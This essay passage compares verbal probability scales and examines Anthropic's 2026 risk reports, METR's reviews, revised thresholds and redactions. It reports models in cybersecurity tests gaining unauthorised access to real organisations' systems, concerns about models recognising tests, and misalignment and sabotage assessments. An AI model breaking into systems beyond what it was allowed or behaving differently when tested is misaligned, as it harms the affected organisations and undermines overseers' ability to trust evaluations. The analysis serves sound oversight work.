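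Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have since attached numbers to their terms, but the numbers differ.

| Term | US intelligence directive | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest term on the scale | "Almost no chance": 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

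A risk of 40% is "unlikely" on the American scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Publishing a scale does not fully prevent misreading, because readers do not always follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people in several countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than its definitions allow. Readers understood the terms better when the text gave the numbers beside the words.

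Neither scale distinguishes between small probabilities finely enough to set a catastrophe threshold. A yearly risk of 0.3% is below the lowest band of the American scale. On the IPCC's scale, both that risk and a risk of one in a billion are "exceptionally unlikely". A developer using the IPCC's scale could therefore raise its estimate of the risk of a disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 200 and still describe it with the same term.

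The IPCC's practice of rating confidence separately from likelihood is more useful. Its confidence ratings, from "very low" to "very high", depend on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. A developer that wrote "below 1 in 10,000 a year, low confidence" would tell readers much more than one that just wrote "very unlikely".

### Deciding without a number

Defenders of probabilities reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that a decision-maker who refuses to state a probability still acts as if she had one. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful and can inform policy. The point about decisions is easy to show with a simple model. Suppose that releasing an AI model brings a benefit B and that a catastrophe, with probability p, would cost L. Releasing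 it is worthwhile on average only if

p < B / L

If a developer puts the benefit of release at $2 billion and the potential cost at $1 trillion, release makes sense only if p, the probability of incurring that cost, is below 1 in 500. A developer that releases has acted as though p were below that figure, even if it says nobody can estimate p, and a regulator that blocks the release with the same view of the costs and benefits has acted as though p were above it. Stating the number does not make it more accurate, but it lets others examine the choice, as Stelling and colleagues argue about risk tolerance.

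Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments should choose policies that make sense under a wide range of risk estimates. This is good advice where such policies exist. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably worth its cost whether the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic is 0.1% or 1%. Decisions about releasing a model leave less room for compromise, although a developer can sometimes limit access to vetted users.

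In the simple model, an estimate of p only has to be accurate enough to place p above or below 1 in 500. If every reasonable estimate lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the developer could release the AI model without settling which was right, because all of them are far below 1 in 500. Before they knew the result of the laboratory trial, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave estimates for a major outbreak from 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) to 1 in 100 (1%). If those were estimates for a single AI model, they would fall on both sides of 1 in 500, and the decision would depend on which experts the developer had asked.

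## How Anthropic's recorded verdicts of 2026 were checked and revised

When experts disagree, it helps if a developer has written down what its staff concluded and why. Anthropic did this several times in 2026, in long reports on the risks from its models. METR, which measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, reviewed parts of these reports, and Anthropic changed several of its conclusions within months.

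### Four verdicts in words

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It gives verdicts on four dangers and covers all of Anthropic's models, including those only its staff can use.

| Danger | Anthropic's verdict, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | "Very low but not negligible" |
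| Automated research speeds up technical progress dangerously | "Very low" |
| Individuals or small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups develop new weapons of these kinds | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

For each danger, Anthropic set out to assess both how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. This partly addresses Koessler and colleagues' concern that if companies count only the risk they add, they could all behave recklessly.

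The verdicts contain no probabilities, and their words do not form a clear scale. In Anthropic's table, "low" is a rating above "very low", but just below the table Anthropic concluded that the risks from all four dangers were "low", so the word also covers "very low". Anthropic did give a figure for the size of the harm from sabotage, saying it was most concerned about sabotage that could, for example, make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. This is a relative increase, so the absolute risk depends on how likely such a catastrophe already was.

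The verdict on automated research concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. In tests, the model completed long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic judged it far from able to automate all the work that research requires. The company also cited a survey of how its staff used the model.

### Why METR rejected the argument but accepted the conclusion

METR reviewed the automated-research section and did not think it adequately supported the verdict. Many of its objections concerned the staff survey, including its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

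Suppose 15 people were asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and 14 said no and one left the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" lowers the 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes only from 19% to 18%, but it also hides the one person who might have disagreed, whose reasons could have pointed to a defeater. Neither percentage is the probability that the model can replace a researcher, because everyone who answered could be wrong for the same reason.

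METR also objected that Anthropic's argument dealt only with full automation. A model that cannot do a researcher's whole job might still make research much faster, which could also be dangerous. METR found this gap by comparing the argument with the danger it was supposed to cover, and a better survey would not have closed it. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, citing its rate of progress.

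From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the verdict because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. There were also no public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence against full automation, since Opus 4.6 was in wide commercial use and a customer who had achieved this would have had reason to say so. It is much weaker evidence against a gradual speed-up.

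METR could find faults such as the miscounted answer because Anthropic had published its reasons and shared some unpublished material. Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR assessed those too. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate.

METR followed a similar procedure for a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It saw an unredacted copy, reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and explained how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). This lets readers see which objections the revision answered.

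### Multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely"

Anthropic made a more formal argument in its next report, which it published on 14 August and which covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August replaces the sabotage section with one on *misalignment*, meaning that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. The section divides the argument into eight claims. In simplified form, they treat the expected harm as a sum:

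expected harm = known + context-dependent + pervasive + engineered

The four terms are the harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations, from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and from misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately. Anthropic rates the expected harm from the first two, and the risk from the fourth, as "low". It calls severe misalignment of the third kind "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also claims that it has considered enough kinds of threat.

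The report has a section of definitions, but its claims contain no numbers, so a reader needs a numerical range for each word to calculate the risk. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "very unlikely" means 0–10%. If "somewhat likely" means 50–70%, the chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and that nothing prevents the resulting harm is between 0 and 5%. On the American intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and the result is between 1.5% and 10%. The chance of catastrophe could be lower, since a misaligned model might not be able to cause one. The IPCC's ranges still allow both a 5% chance of catastrophe, which would be alarming, and a chance near zero, which would not.

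The verdict that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and, separately, on its tests of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and, separately, on an examination of how it trained the current models.

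Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose that each of these, on its own, would move someone from even odds to a probability of 20% for "unlikely" or 35% for "somewhat unlikely". The corresponding odds are 1 to 4 and 7 to 13. If the four are independent, the combined odds are

1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 × 1/4 ≈ 0.018

or a probability just under 2%. If all four repeat the same underlying evidence, the probability stays at about 20%. They probably overlap to some extent. If Anthropic's tests cannot detect misalignment, for instance, the clean results for the current models mean little, and so does an apparently good record for the earlier ones.

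The formal structure is still useful because a critic can argue that a particular claim is the weakest, or that two claims depend on the same tests, which is more helpful than disagreeing with the overall rating. Anthropic also lists ways its argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. But without numbers, nobody can calculate whether the sum is "low", since several terms that each just qualify as "low" could add up to something that does not.

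### From "very low" to "low"

Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, but assessed the risk as "higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model on 1 September, attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

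People disagree about what such cases show. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated may have no harmful aims, though it may also have ignored signs that the target was real. According to a list of criticisms in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back.

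The higher rating makes sense on the mixed reading even if Anthropic's central estimate did not move, because greater uncertainty can raise the mean. But a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks its models are more dangerous or just thinks it knows less about them.

A fourth incident shows how heavily checking can depend on outside reviewers. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that the company found in August while collecting material for METR. One of them recorded the fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

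The break-in had therefore happened before Anthropic published its February verdict on sabotage, which focused on that model. The assessors may still have reasoned sensibly from what they knew. METR brought the missing evidence to light by requesting transcripts, without having to find a flaw in their reasoning.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search deliberately included many transcripts from tests unrelated to hacking, so the resulting rate of about 1 in 120 million would mean little.

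Finding all four known cases does not prove that the search was thorough. A search with a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if Anthropic designed the search with those cases in mind.

### An eleven-month gap in biological safeguards

Anthropic also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons, because some of the safeguards it relied on had not been working. The safeguards listed in the February report included classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the failure in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) ("Anthropic accepted chats with bioweapon filters off for 11 months").

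From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers for biological weapons were not working on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the conversations. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use. This suggests there was little misuse, provided Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations. But the February verdict relied on the safeguard, so it was unsupported wherever the safeguard was off, whether or not anyone took advantage.

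Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems it did not know about. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the discovery raised the probability of the "other" scenario. This seems right, since a company that has overlooked one gap for eleven months has less reason to trust its list of dangers.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes the change as a quiet retroactive revision and reports that the new rating was no higher than "low". iXBT also links the gap to the higher rating for misalignment, but Anthropic attributed that rating to the cybersecurity incidents.

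Coarse ratings like these are easy to lose track of. ai.rud.is describes automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February, so this rating had also risen.

The August report also contains a critique by Claude Mythos 5, one of the models it assesses. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents and asked whether the report was honest. According to iXBT, Mythos 5 called it mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair. Mythos 5 is an unusual reviewer because the report concerns its own trustworthiness. Outsiders can at least learn from the critique that something was left out, though they cannot assess an incident they have not seen.

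### Thresholds that changed along with the verdicts

Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds during the period the August report covers. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons had applied to models that could significantly help attackers. The new wording applies to models that functionally replace rare human expertise. iXBT calls this a relaxation, and the new wording does appear to cover fewer models. For example, a model that halved the time a team of experts needed would arguably help significantly without replacing any of the experts.

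A reasonable argument for the new wording is that the threshold now concerns the ability that matters most, if Anthropic is right that rare expertise is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the new threshold. That judgement does not show whether the model would also have fallen short of the old one.

Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy as it stood in November. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace.

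A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computing power, could plausibly account for a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

This definition is much more precise than "meaningful assistance". An outsider with the data could measure the pace and argue about the baseline. The definition also covers the possibility METR had found missing in February, although METR's review may not have prompted the change.

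Developers should be able to improve a poor definition, but here the company that must comply with the threshold also decides what it means. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so relying on it means trusting the company. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording for at least one report after each change, much as METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three scoring rules.

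### More access and more redactions

METR reviewed two parts of the August report that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up the result as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

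Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can make a run of favourable reviews weaker evidence, because readers would see only the METR reviews that Anthropic allowed.

The November work was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

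The reviewers saw a great deal in November, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got the conclusions without it. In October, Anthropic had removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen little.

METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

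Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

The safety argument for redaction is serious, but outsiders cannot tell which redactions it justifies and which only protect Anthropic's business. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

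### A factor just below two

METR's main estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By this estimate, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends well below and well above the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, so the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the pace of progress had doubled.

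The choice of analysis mattered at least as much as the statistical uncertainty. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This judgement is less critical than it might be, because Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress. If progress had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, which would not meet a threshold that required AI alone to double it.

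Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of these answers came from informal polls, which are open to the objections METR raised about Anthropic's survey in February. Even if the answers were accurate, staff can be much faster at their own tasks while the company's overall progress only doubles, for example because they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

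Alongside this assessment, METR compared the public August report with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures.

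Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old pace. The public wording may have accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how uncertain the estimate was and how close it was to the threshold. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

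METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. It also called it plausible that those models had already crossed what it termed the early-warning threshold. These positions are compatible because models can cross such a threshold before the danger is great. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

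Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her view that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote this in November, so she may not have disagreed with her colleagues about July.

### A threshold met by forecast

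Anthropic announced its own conclusion in a filing for its planned stock-market flotation, and Zinner traced how the wording changed. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already failed to notice one in time. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

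The day before, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), along with a system card on the model's risks. In the card, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic said it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic published it | Conclusion on automated research |
|---|---|---|
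| February | Risk Report | Risk "very low" |
| 14 August | Risk Report | Acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | Risk low |
| 2 November | Amended filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models |

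In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers over the card's verdict. The card and the filing are consistent, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns progress across several. But the threshold depends on the pace of progress across models, so readers could not tell from a verdict on Mythos 5.2 alone whether Anthropic had met it. Anyone who read only the card would have missed the filing's more important conclusion, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

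METR's review may have contributed to the change. METR finished its work at Anthropic in late October and published the review five days before the final filing, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion from its own data, and a company selling shares has another reason to be frank, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

The threshold for the pace of progress fits the mixed reading best. The future pace will be measurable, but Anthropic judged it before the measurements existed. Allowing this is reasonable because test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is done, so a company that waited for a measured doubling would act too late.

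A forecast also needs a level of confidence, and "expect" does not specify one. It could mean that Anthropic's mean forecast was at least a doubling, or that the company thought a doubling was more likely than not. A forecast can meet one of these tests and fail the other, as can an estimate of risk.

Anthropic published its judgement without stating what acceleration factor it expected, which future models it had in mind or when it expected the acceleration. METR could not supply these details because Anthropic redacted material that included forecasts for future models.

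Anthropic has since postponed its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training and that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

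The delay will make the forecast harder to check. If progress over the next year turns out not to have doubled, Anthropic may have forecast badly, or it may have slowed down enough to make a good forecast wrong. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what factor Anthropic had expected and what training schedule it had assumed.
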